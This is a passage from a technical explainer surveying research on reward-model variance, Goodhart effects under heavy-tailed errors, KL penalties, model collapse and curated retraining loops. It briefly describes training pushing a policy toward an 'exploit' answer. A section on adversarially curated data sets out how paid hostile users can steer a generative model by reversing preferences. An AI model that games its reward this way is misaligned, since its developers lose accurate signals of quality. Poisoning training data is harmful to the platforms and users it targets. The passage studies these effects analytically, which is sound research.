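Suppose a policy gives a good answer and a bad answer a probability of 0.5 each. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the answers correctly. With a learning rate of 1, the first training step raises the good answer's logit by 0.25 under the first reward model and by 0.005, a fiftieth as much, under the second.

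Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a general version of this result. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average variance of the reward model's scores)^(−1/3)

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to both the score used in training and true quality. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps. The hard part of the proof is showing that a gradient that starts small can't grow quickly enough to make up for the slow start.

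Developers usually judge reward models by accuracy, the share of pairs of outputs that they rank correctly. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly the same score to all the outputs the policy is likely to produce. Training with a very inaccurate one can be much faster. For example, with 100 possible outputs, a reward model could rank at most 2 percent of pairs correctly but give one good output a high score, and training would quickly make that output common. Razin and colleagues prove this for simple policies with a separate number for each output. Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking of outputs, not the gaps between their scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there.

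They then tested the theory on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a high-quality reward model as a stand-in for true quality. They trained other reward models on that model's judgements, with different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and outputs from elsewhere. They also made a version of the high-quality model that kept its rankings but shrank the gaps between its scores.

| Reward model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's outputs |
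|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Half of the training prompts used the policy's outputs | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained only on other outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Stand-in for true quality | 0.256 | 100% |
| Stand-in with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

The version with smaller gaps raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the imperfect proxies raised true quality faster than training on the stand-in for true quality. After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores and a negative correlation with accuracy, partly because the reward models included a perfectly accurate one built to have low variance. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

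High variance helps only if the reward model is accurate enough. In further experiments with public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters and policies of up to about 3 billion, one reward model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in proxy score. But it was inaccurate, so it did not produce the largest gains in true quality. The best reward model also differed between policies, because the variance depends on which outputs a policy is likely to produce. A high-variance proxy's early lead may not last. In longer runs, true quality levelled off sooner than it did with the stand-in, and Razin and colleagues warn that it may fall.

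Some training methods partly correct for low variance. The version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation of a group's scores treats scores of 0.51 and 0.49 the same as scores of 1 and 0. It also enlarges small differences that are only errors in scoring.

When a reward model gives outputs the same score, training leaves their probabilities unchanged, whereas in a used-car market the best cars are driven out because buyers can't tell them from bad ones.

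### The optimizer's curse

Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if no single estimate is biased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this effect in business decisions, such as when analysts choose among projects. Suppose three projects are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen project falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the numbers in their article but confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

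If some estimates are noisier than others, the curse also affects which options win. For example, two groups of outputs might be equally common, with true quality that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 2 in one group and 0.5 in the other, and developers keep every output that scores above 3.

| Standard deviation of errors | Share that passes | Mean score of those that pass | Their mean true quality |
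|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0% | 4.04 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.34 | 2.67 |

About 96 percent of the outputs that pass come from the noisy group, although the two groups are equally good. This is variance selection, and unlike unraveling, it raises the mean true quality, from 0 at the start to 0.88 among the outputs that pass. The loss is relative to what better selection could have achieved.

Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate towards the average by an amount that depends on its reliability. In the noisy group, quality accounts for a fifth of the variance in scores, so developers would multiply those scores by 0.2 and the other group's by 0.8. A cut-off of 1.2 on the adjusted scores passes the same number of outputs as before but reverses the groups' pass rates, to 9 percent for the accurately scored group and 0.4 percent for the noisy one. The mean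 true quality of the outputs that pass rises from 0.88 to 1.60. The adjustment requires developers to know which scores are unreliable.

Gradient training has no cut-off. Under the natural gradient, it multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(score × t), where t is the amount of training. At t = 1, the noisy group makes up 87 percent of the policy's outputs, but mean true quality is exactly 1 in both groups. The means are equal because each score is the sum of quality and error, so the multiplier is exp(quality × t) × exp(error × t). If the errors are independent of quality, the second factor does not change the distribution of quality within a group.

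Here the noise inflates the mean proxy score to 4.5 but does not reduce true quality. It becomes a disadvantage if developers limit how far the policy may move from its starting point, because the noisy group has to move four times as far as the other, measured by KL divergence, to reach the same quality.

Variance selection can occur only if an output's error stays the same each time the reward model scores it. If the model gave the output a new random error each time, the errors would average out over many samples. Sampling can even work against variable options, as in the hot stove effect, where a learner gives up on a good option after early bad luck.

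Variance selection can lower true quality, however, when the outputs that are hardest to score are also worse. Suppose the noisy group's mean true quality is −3 and the other group's is 0, with everything else as before. The policy's mean quality rises from −1.5 to 0.33 at t = 1.2, because the accurately scored group gains share at first. But the noisy group's more extreme scores eventually outweigh its lower average. By t = 2.25 it makes up 94 percent of outputs, and mean quality has dropped to −0.57. Mean quality then rises again as training continues to select the better outputs within the noisy group.

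### Errors with heavy tails

When errors are independent of true quality, selection for high scores can't push mean quality below its starting level. A better output can pass any given cut-off with a smaller upward error, so it is at least as likely to pass as a worse one. In a lemons market, by contrast, better cars are more likely to be withdrawn from sale. The better output's advantage can still shrink to nothing if a few errors are very large.

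Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a bug adds 10 points to the score of one output in a thousand, regardless of quality. With a cut-off of 0.97, the outputs that pass have a mean quality of about 0.97. With a cut-off of 0.999, half of them passed because of the bug, and the mean is 0.75. With a cut-off anywhere from 1 to 10, only outputs with the bug pass, and their mean quality is 0.5, the same as with no selection.

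Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Under a power law, the chance of an error above x might be 1/x³, so errors above 2x are only eight times rarer than errors above x. Normal distributions have light tails, so very large errors almost never occur.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows how true quality changes as the cut-off rises, for several kinds of error. In most of its cases, the error is independent of quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption.

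| Quality and error | Mean quality as the cut-off rises | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Both normal, independent | Keeps rising | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Quality from 0 to 1, exponential error, independent | Rises, then levels off | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Quality from 0 to 1, power-law error, independent | Rises, then falls back to its starting level | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Quality of 0 or more, heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest for poor outputs | Falls to the minimum of 0 | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
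| Quality of 0 or less, error with heavier tails for worse outputs | Eventually falls without limit | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |

A high correlation between score and quality offers little protection against heavy tails. With power-law errors and limited quality, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the decline can begin once the share selected falls to about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation across all outputs. For a correlation of 0.99, that share is about 14 percent. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

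In the table's last case, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality. Only the tail differs, so checking the error's average and variance would not reveal a problem.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's example shows that heavier tails do not always do more damage. Mean quality starts at 1. When the chance of an error above x is proportional to 1/x², mean quality falls roughly in proportion to 1/m² as the cut-off m rises. When the chance is proportional to 1/x³, a lighter tail, mean quality falls faster, roughly in proportion to 1/m³. This is because an output in their model must have a quality very close to 0 to receive a huge error, and with the lighter tail it must be even closer.

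They also studied quality and error that are jointly normal but related. The mean quality of the selected outputs then changes in proportion to

(variance of quality) + (covariance of quality and error)

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that quality varies more than error. This guarantees that the variance of quality plus its covariance with the error is positive, so quality keeps rising. If the error varies more, the sum can be negative. For example, if quality has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, the sum is −0.5 and any selection for high scores lowers quality. But this sum is also the covariance between score and quality, so a proxy with a negative sum is bad from the start, and developers could notice. If quality and error are jointly normal, a proxy that starts out useful does not become harmful under a stricter cut-off.

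### The limits of a KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail to protect true quality when scores have heavy tails. A policy can then have an arbitrarily high mean score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If true quality has light tails, such a policy is hardly better than the starting one.

The proof shifts a tiny amount of probability to outputs with enormous scores. Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³, so one output in a billion scores above 1,000. If the policy produces such outputs one time in a thousand, its mean score rises by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of only 0.013. Producing outputs that score above a million one time in a million raises the mean by the same amount, with a divergence of about 0.00003. With an exponential tail, scores above 1,000 are far rarer, so producing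 them one time in a thousand would require a divergence of about 1, and the penalty rules out the shift.

This part of the argument does not require error and quality to be independent, but it shows only that such policies exist. Reinforcement learning might never sample an output that starts with a probability of one in a billion. Kwa and colleagues say that the result depends on how training proceeds and the divergence is more likely to grow than to vanish.

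They also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if error and quality are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit. The two groups of outputs with normal errors behaved this way.

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by a chatbot but were harder to classify on random strings of text. The researchers also ran an automated search for text with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best result 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 points in mean score, so the penalty would easily outweigh the gain. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of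 possible texts. A year later, Majka and El-Mhamdi still listed measuring tails in real applications as future work.

### Errors that depend on quality

Light-tailed errors don't easily explain why gold scores rose and then fell in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's overoptimisation experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, since pushing a policy towards high errors may also push it towards features that people dislike. They also mention that the reward models in those experiments may have had heavier tails than the open reward models.

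The three-answer example from the discussion of proxies supports the first explanation. Training left the policy worse than it began, and heavy tails were not the cause, because the scores ranged only from 0 to 1.5. The poor and good answers had no error, while the exploit, the worst of the three, had an error of 2.5.

Dependence between error and quality can do damage even if the errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs within 1 point of the average receive normal errors with a variance of 4, and the reward model scores all other outputs perfectly. Mean quality is about 0.74 among outputs that score above 1, but only 0.34 among those that score above 3, because lucky ordinary outputs crowd out excellent ones. As the cut-off rises further, the mean approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues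 say, because ordinary outputs near the top of their range need slightly less luck to pass. Their point still holds, since no cut-off selects mainly excellent outputs.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a much broader conclusion from the work on tails. They argue that nobody can write down everything developers want from a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can know the tail of the error. The error can grow in any direction that the proxy leaves out, so its tail is unlikely to be lighter than that of true quality. They call harmful overoptimisation a "plausible default". Because nobody can locate the turning point in advance, they propose a firm limit on how far developers optimise such systems.

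The argument is strongest as a warning against relying on an untested proxy. It includes no new theorem or experiment, and not knowing the tail of an error does not establish that it is heavy. The theorems it relies on also cover only specific distributions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law "strong" when score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scorers. Their independent power-law errors meet this condition even though mean quality falls only to its starting level. Quality falls below that level only in the examples where error depends on quality.

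Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule can limit the damage, and so can a separate measure of quality. Both require reliable information about what the proxy leaves out, so neither removes the problem that Maier and colleagues describe.

### Noise in the gradient

Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of estimating gradients from small samples, adds noise directly to the network's parameters. This noise occurs even if every score or label is correct, so it isn't a form of variance selection among outputs.

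*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) showed that this noise can pull a network's parameters towards states that make it equivalent to a simpler network. In one such state, all the parameters leading into and out of a unit are exactly zero. In most common kinds of network, their gradients are then zero too, so the unit stays inactive. In another such state, two units in the same layer have exactly the same parameters, so they receive identical updates and remain duplicates.

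The noise pulls parameters towards zero because it shrinks as they do. If each step multiplies a parameter by either 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chances, its average stays the same, but one step of each kind multiplies it by 0.75, so over many steps it almost certainly shrinks towards zero. A useful pattern in the data pushes the parameter up, and the network learns the pattern only if this push is stronger than the pull of the noise.

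In a simple linear model, Chen and colleagues found that a network never learns a pattern whose strength is below

learning rate × (noise level)² / 2

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a noise level of 2, the threshold is 0.2. The network would learn a pattern of strength 0.5 but not one of strength 0.1. If developers then cut the learning rate to 0.01, the threshold drops to 0.02 and the network can begin to learn the weaker pattern, but slowly, because the relevant parameters are already close to zero.

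This can keep the network's training loss higher than it would otherwise be, but it often improves results on new data, because many weak patterns are accidents of the training set. Chen and colleagues tested the idea on two standard image-recognition networks. Higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct active units. Keeping the learning rate high for longer before cutting it left the networks with fewer distinct units and higher accuracy on test images, even though accuracy had stopped improving before the cut. The sample size had a less regular effect.

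The benefit depends on weak patterns being unimportant. A pattern can be weak because it concerns a rare situation, and a network that ignores it may handle that situation badly. Inactive units may also be a problem if a network has to keep learning, although later research has not settled whether they cause networks to lose the ability to learn. Chen and colleagues did not test language models, and their theory treats training as a continuous process.

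Gradient noise makes a model lose the weakest patterns first. A pattern's strength is how clearly it shows up in the training data relative to the noise, so a valuable pattern is at risk only if it is also faint. Developers can use a smaller learning rate, which lowers the strength a pattern needs to persist, or strengthen the pattern by adding more examples of it.

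## What changes when models are retrained on their own outputs?

In a retraining loop, one model's outputs become training data for the next. Each round therefore changes the conditions for the next, as in a lemons market but not in a single training run on a fixed proxy. Outputs that the first model rarely produces are rare in the second model's training data. Some kinds of output can disappear from the loop by chance, or because people keep choosing others.

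### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

The simplest retraining loop has no selection. A program draws 100 numbers from a bell curve, fits a new bell curve to them, and repeats the process with the new curve. It fits each curve by maximum likelihood, which means picking the curve that makes the sample most probable. The new variance is then the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. This is slightly too small on average, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. With 100 numbers, the expected variance shrinks by 1 percent a generation, to about 37 percent of its original value after 100 generations.

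A standard correction, dividing by 99 instead of 100, keeps the expected variance constant. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the variance still shrinks to zero in each individual run. The average stays constant only because a few runs with very large variance offset the many in which it has almost vanished. After 100 generations, the variance in a typical run falls to about 36 percent of its original value with the correction and 13 percent without it. Larger samples slow the shrinkage roughly in proportion to their size, so Suresh and colleagues expect it to take a long time in models that fit very large data sets well.

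The centre of the curve drifts too. Under maximum likelihood, the centre's expected squared distance from its starting point grows by exactly as much as the expected variance shrinks. Each run ends at a single number, and over many runs those numbers are as spread out as the original curve. If the numbers measured quality, a run might end high or low, but the average over runs would not change, whereas average quality in a lemons market only falls.

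### Model collapse

Models retrained on their own outputs can degenerate, a process that Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. At first, the models lose rare material. Later, their outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less.

Rare material disappears first because a sample can miss it. If an item makes up one in a thousand outputs, a sample of 1,000 misses it 37 percent of the time, and a model that copies the proportions in that sample will never produce the item again. Suresh and colleagues' formula gives a word that appears 100 times in a large original text about an 86 percent chance of surviving 100 rounds, and a word that appears once about a 2 percent chance. A word's expected share of the text stays the same from round to round, so a word that starts with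 a fifth of the text will eventually be the only word left in a fifth of runs and vanish in the others.

Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They had it write a continuation of every passage, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated the process. Later models still learned part of the task but predicted real text less well. When each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data, the decline was minor. Later models wrote more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages.

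The models got worse but were far from breaking down completely. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that in an earlier version of the experiments, the error measure rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. The models also generated text with beam search, which looks for the likeliest continuations, so this method, rather than retraining, may explain some of the narrowing.

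### Keeping the original data

In most of the early experiments, each generation's outputs replaced the previous training data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding the outputs to all the earlier data. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. The error on test stories rose with each round when new data replaced old, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated.

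They also proved a result for linear regression, where each model fits a line to noisy data and the next fits a line to the first model's noisy predictions. If new data replace old, the error after n rounds is n times the first model's. If data accumulate, it is

first model's error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The data added in round i make up a share 1/i of the pool at that point, so the effect of their noise on the squared error shrinks to 1/i². The sum of these 1/i² terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

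| Round | New data replace old | New data replace old, in growing amounts | Data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |

In the middle column, a model trained on ever larger sets of purely synthetic data still gets worse without limit, though slowly, so the benefit of accumulation does not come just from more data. With accumulation, the error stays bounded even though the original data make up only 1 percent of the pool by round 100.

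Accumulation worked less well for images. A model trained on photographs of faces kept getting slightly worse. Its faces still varied in major ways, but it no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier study, with a different kind of model and much less data, in which performance fell quickly despite accumulation.

Keeping old data would slow the unraveling of a lemons market but not stop it. Suppose buyers in the first car market based each offer on the average quality over all past rounds, weighted equally. After 100 rounds the offer would be about 0.52 instead of practically zero, but it would keep falling, and buyers would overpay in every round. Keeping old data protects a model from sampling noise because the noise is independent from round to round, so much of it cancels out. The effect of better cars withdrawing doesn't cancel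 out, because it lowers the average in every round.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Much of the disagreement since then concerns what counts as collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 publications and found eight definitions, including any increase in error, an error that grows without limit, and the loss of rare material. In one graph, a measure of error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One group called this collapse, while another took it as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse.

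Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, especially that all earlier data is deleted after each round. They still regard the loss of rare material as a real threat. Two of the four researchers also worked on the accumulation study. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging individual runs rather than averages, because developers of large models can afford only one sequence of models. The bell curve with the corrected variance shows how far a single run can differ from the average.

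Later theory has made the conditions for collapse more exact. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that train on each other's outputs. Whether a model collapses depends on whether data can reach it, directly or through other models, from a model with no stable source. A model can therefore train entirely on synthetic data and remain stable if the model supplying that data is stable. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) covers a more realistic case, in which fresh real data and synthetic data arrive together and accumulate.

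Researchers now broadly agree that repeatedly training models only on synthetic data, with nothing kept from earlier rounds, degrades them in the standard settings. It is less settled whether accumulation, which means keeping the earlier data and adding to it, is enough to prevent this. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a proof that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions, and another study in which biased selection of samples speeds up collapse.

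### Retraining on outputs that people choose

Selection is common in practice. Many image generators offer four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. Some training data sets contain only the pictures users picked.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, model this choice. The current model produces K candidates, and each has a reward r that describes how much people like it. Let v be exp(r). People pick a candidate with probability

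its v / (sum of v over all K candidates)

so they pick a candidate with twice the v of another twice as often. The next model then trains only on the picks. Their Lemma 2.2 gives the least that a round can achieve:

next mean v ≥ current mean v + ((K − 1) / K) × Var(v) / (highest v)

Suppose a model produces two outputs equally often, one with v = 2 and the other with v = 1, and people choose between two candidates. Half of the pairs contain both outputs, and people pick the better one in two-thirds of those pairs. The better output's share rises from 50 to about 58 percent, and the mean v rises from 1.5 to about 1.58, slightly more than the 1.56 that the lemma guarantees.

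The mean rises because candidates with a higher v are more likely to be picked. The gain from each set of candidates depends on the squared differences between their v values, and the average of these over all sets is proportional to the variance. Since the mean can't exceed the highest v, the gains must eventually shrink to zero, and so must the variance. The lemma assumes that rewards have an upper limit, that the first model gives some probability to outputs with rewards near that limit, and that each new model reproduces the distribution of the picks exactly.

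With very many candidates, each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(r) and rescales. After t rounds, the model has the same probabilities as a policy trained for an amount t with r as its proxy. Ferbach and colleagues note that this is equivalent to reinforcement learning under a KL penalty. If people's rewards equal the proxy scores in the three-answer example, eight rounds of choosing would therefore make the exploit the most common answer here too, without any reward model.

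### Mixing in reference data

Ferbach and colleagues also study loops that mix the picks with reference data, either real data or outputs of the first model. If reference data make up half of each round's training set, every output keeps at least half its probability in the reference data. They prove that the mean v then stays above its starting value, as long as rewards differ. They also bound how far the model can move, but only when the picks make up less than 1/K of the data, where K is the number of candidates (a quarter for four candidates).

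In the three-answer example with a very large number of candidates and half reference data, the exploit settles at about 15 percent of outputs. Mean true quality rises from 0.38 to 0.53 in the first three rounds, then falls and settles at about 0.32. The reference data keep the exploit from taking over here, but they cannot correct people's mistaken preference for it.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and cats. In each of ten rounds, a model generated 50,000 images and a program kept 2,500, using a reward based on a classifier's output. When the reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the model ended up producing almost only airplanes. In another test, the reward was the highest probability the classifier gave to any class. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but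 the mix of classes still became more and more uneven because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. When two-thirds of the training data was real, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward rose before levelling off.

### Hostile users

People do not always choose in good faith. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to make bad choices on a rival's platform. Let f be the share of choices that these people make, and let z play the same role for their preferences as v does for genuine ones. With many candidates, Wei and Zhang's formula for the new probabilities implies

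change in mean v = (1 − f) × Var(v) / (mean v) + f × Cov(v, z) / (mean z)

The first term is never negative, but the second is negative if hostile users tend to pick what genuine users dislike, and it can outweigh the first.

In the example with two equally common outputs, hostile users whose preferences exactly reverse those of genuine users would have to make half the choices to stop the mean from rising. If the hostile users preferred the worse output nine to one, they would need to make only about 29 percent of the choices, so a minority with strong preferences can cancel out a majority with mild ones.

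Wei and Zhang tested such attacks on CIFAR-10, with simulated users who liked airplanes best and generally preferred lower-numbered classes. An attack could reverse 20 percent of the recorded preferences. After random reversals, the model still produced a fair share of the preferred classes, but reversals chosen to do the most damage led it to produce mainly the least preferred ones, such as horses and ships. The images did not become noticeably worse, so a check of image quality would have missed the attack. Adding real data moved the mix of classes towards that of the real photographs but not towards what users wanted. Wei and Zhang assumed that the attacker knew what share of its changes would get through, which a real attacker may not know.

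### Conflicting preferences

*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formula for a different purpose. In its retraining loop, each choice among candidate outputs follows one preference with probability q and a conflicting one otherwise. The paper proves that a model can then keep producing outputs that satisfy each preference, even without real data. The proof requires many candidates, two separate groups of outputs, each close to the best under one preference, and a steady loss of share for all other outputs. The groups must also differ enough that choices under one preference rarely favour the other preference's group. If they differ completely, the share of outputs in the first preference's group approaches q.

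The loop is stable because a group of outputs that becomes rare is chosen more often than its share. Suppose two preferences each govern half the choices, and the group favored by the first has shrunk to 10 percent of outputs. With many candidates to choose from, some will almost always come from that group, so one of them is chosen nearly every time the first preference applies, and the group's share returns to about half in one round. In a lemons market, by contrast, when the best cars leave, the next best become more likely to leave.

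The number of candidates matters, however. Suppose people choose between only two candidates, and the first preference governs 40 percent of the choices. A rare group is often absent from the pair, so its share falls from 10 to about 8 percent in one round and continues towards zero.

Falahati and colleagues also ran their loop on CIFAR-10, with each preference favouring one class. The table's effective number of classes is calculated from entropy, as the effective number of correct solutions was earlier. The image score measures distance from real photographs, so lower is better.

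| Preferences | Share of choices under each | Effective number of classes | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 1.03 | 100.0 |
| Two | 10% and 90% | 1.01 | 90.1 |
| Two | 30% and 70% | 1.04 | 83.2 |
| Two | 40% and 60% | 2.2 | 80.2 |
| Two | 50% and 50% | 3.0 | 77.6 |
| Five | 20% each | 5.4 | 35.9 |

Balanced preferences preserved variety, but a preference that governed 30 percent of choices did little to preserve the class it favored. Two classes in proportions of 30 to 70 would have an effective number of classes of 1.84, but the measured value was 1.04. The theorem's conditions may not have held, for example because there were too few candidates or the rewards did not separate the classes enough. The better image scores don't prove that individual pictures improved, since a model that produces more classes is automatically closer to a collection with ten classes.

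Wei and Zhang's hostile users have the same mathematical effect as Falahati and colleagues' second preference. Both preserve outputs that the first group of users would have eliminated. Whether that counts as an attack or as protection for a minority depends on whose preferences the developers want to serve.

### Which outputs disappear first?

Suppose the five items of quality 1 to 5, which left the car market from the best down, are instead outputs in a retraining loop. Without selection, the rarest output is the most likely to disappear, whatever its quality. The loop could lose its best output, 5, or its worst, 1, in which case average quality would rise. Either way, the remaining outputs take over the missing one's share, so its loss doesn't put the next best at greater risk.

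When retraining selects outputs by score, the lowest-scoring output loses share fastest. If scores match quality, the lowest-scoring output is output 1, the worst, and the losses proceed from there up through the better ones, as in GRPO.

The retraining loop most closely resembles unraveling when people give better outputs lower scores. Suppose all five outputs start out equally common, people choose from a very large number of candidates, and each output's reward is minus its quality. Average quality then falls from 3 to about 1.5 in one round. Output 5 loses the largest proportion of its share, followed by output 4. As in a market, each round starts from the previous round's picks.

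Even so, the best outputs disappear because people reject them, not because anyone withholds them. Raising every reward equally would therefore not bring them back, but reversing the scores would. With rewards equal to quality, one round of choices would make the five outputs equally common again, and a second would raise average quality to about 4.5.

That recovery is possible only while the model still produces all five outputs. If output 5 is missing from a round's training data and the next model stops producing it, people can't choose it, however highly they would score it. The owner of a car withdrawn from the market still has it, but developers can restore a lost output only if they kept the original data or can find the material elsewhere.

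## Does unraveling return when participants can leave the training pool?

In a retraining loop, people change a model's training data by choosing among its outputs. They can also change the data by leaving, which is exit in the economic sense. A person who stops using a service no longer supplies it with data, and an organisation in a joint project can withdraw and train a model alone.

The consequences depend on who leaves. If users leave because a model works badly for them, the next model works even worse for their group. If organisations leave because their data are better than everyone else's, the project can unravel in the way Akerlof described.

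### Users who leave a model that serves them badly

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled a service, such as a speech recogniser, whose developers retrain it in every round on data from its current users. The users belong to several groups, but the developers do not know who belongs to which. They minimise the average loss over all users, so a small group has little influence on the model. The size of each group then changes according to

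next number of users = current number × ν(the group's loss) + new arrivals

The retention function ν gives the share of a group's users who stay. This share falls as the group's loss rises. The number of new arrivals is fixed.

In the simplest example, every user is at either −1 or +1, and the model outputs one number for everybody. A user's loss is the squared distance between that number and the user's position, so the average loss is lowest when the model outputs the average position. With two equal groups, the output is 0 and everyone has a loss of 1. If ν is exp(−loss), 37 percent of each group stays each round, and the groups remain equal unless something disturbs them.

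However, this fair outcome is unstable. If the group at +1 becomes slightly larger, the output moves towards +1, which lowers that group's loss and raises the other's. Hashimoto and colleagues derive a stability test that compares how much the groups' losses respond to a change in the mix with how sensitive retention is to loss. In this example, the first quantity is 4, and the fair outcome is unstable when it exceeds about 3.4. A small gap between the groups therefore grows by about 10% each round.

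Suppose the service starts with 316 users, 55 percent of them at +1, and 100 new users join each group in every round.

| Round | Smaller group's share | Smaller group's loss | Larger group's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 1.21 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 37% | 1.57 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 23% | 2.35 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 12% | 3.11 | 0.06 | 0.42 |

The smaller group still has about 105 users in round 30, because 100 join each round, but about 96 percent of them leave before the next one. The average loss has dropped by more than half, so developers who watch only the average would see a model that keeps improving. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, point out that overall accuracy can rise in this way because a shrinking minority counts for less. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls this process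 a sampling feedback loop and says it may be hard to detect. For example, once non-native speakers have given up on a speech recogniser, its developers receive recordings only from native speakers.

The instability is worse if the loss is the plain distance instead of its square. The average loss is then lowest at the median position, which jumps all the way to the larger group as soon as the groups differ in size. Hashimoto and colleagues show that no retention function can stabilise the fair outcome with this loss.

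They also simulated a less artificial task, in which a model learns a straight line that separates two classes of points. One line works well for both groups of users, but the line that is best for either group alone is right only half the time for the other. The groups started at the same size with similar accuracy, 1,000 new users joined each group per round, and users left in proportion to the model's error rate for their group. On most runs, chance differences were enough to make one group's accuracy fall rapidly after about 300 rounds, and by round 500 almost none of the data came from that group. The group still had users, because a group with a 50 percent error rate levels off at 2,000, but a group with almost no errors can grow to several hundred thousand in 500 rounds.

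### Guarding against the worst-case loss

Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Developers consider every way of reweighting the examples within a set limit, and minimise the highest average loss that any of these reweightings could produce. They do not need to know who belongs to which group, only a lower bound s on the smallest group's share. If the limit is a chi-squared divergence of (1/s − 1)², the permitted reweightings include counting any one group alone, even the smallest. The worst-case loss is therefore at least as high as any group's loss, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on every group's loss. In practice, training ignores examples with a loss below some threshold and minimises the squared excess of the rest.

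For the users at −1 and +1, the reweighting can put all the weight on whichever group is worse off, so the best output is 0 however unequal the groups are. If the developers switched to DRO in round 30, both groups would again keep 37 percent of their users and gain 100 per round. The smaller group's share would recover from 12 to 45 percent in three rounds, but average loss would rise from 0.42 to 1. In the simulation with two classes, DRO held accuracy at about 80 percent, and accuracy was about 75 percent even for a group that made up 1 percent of the data.

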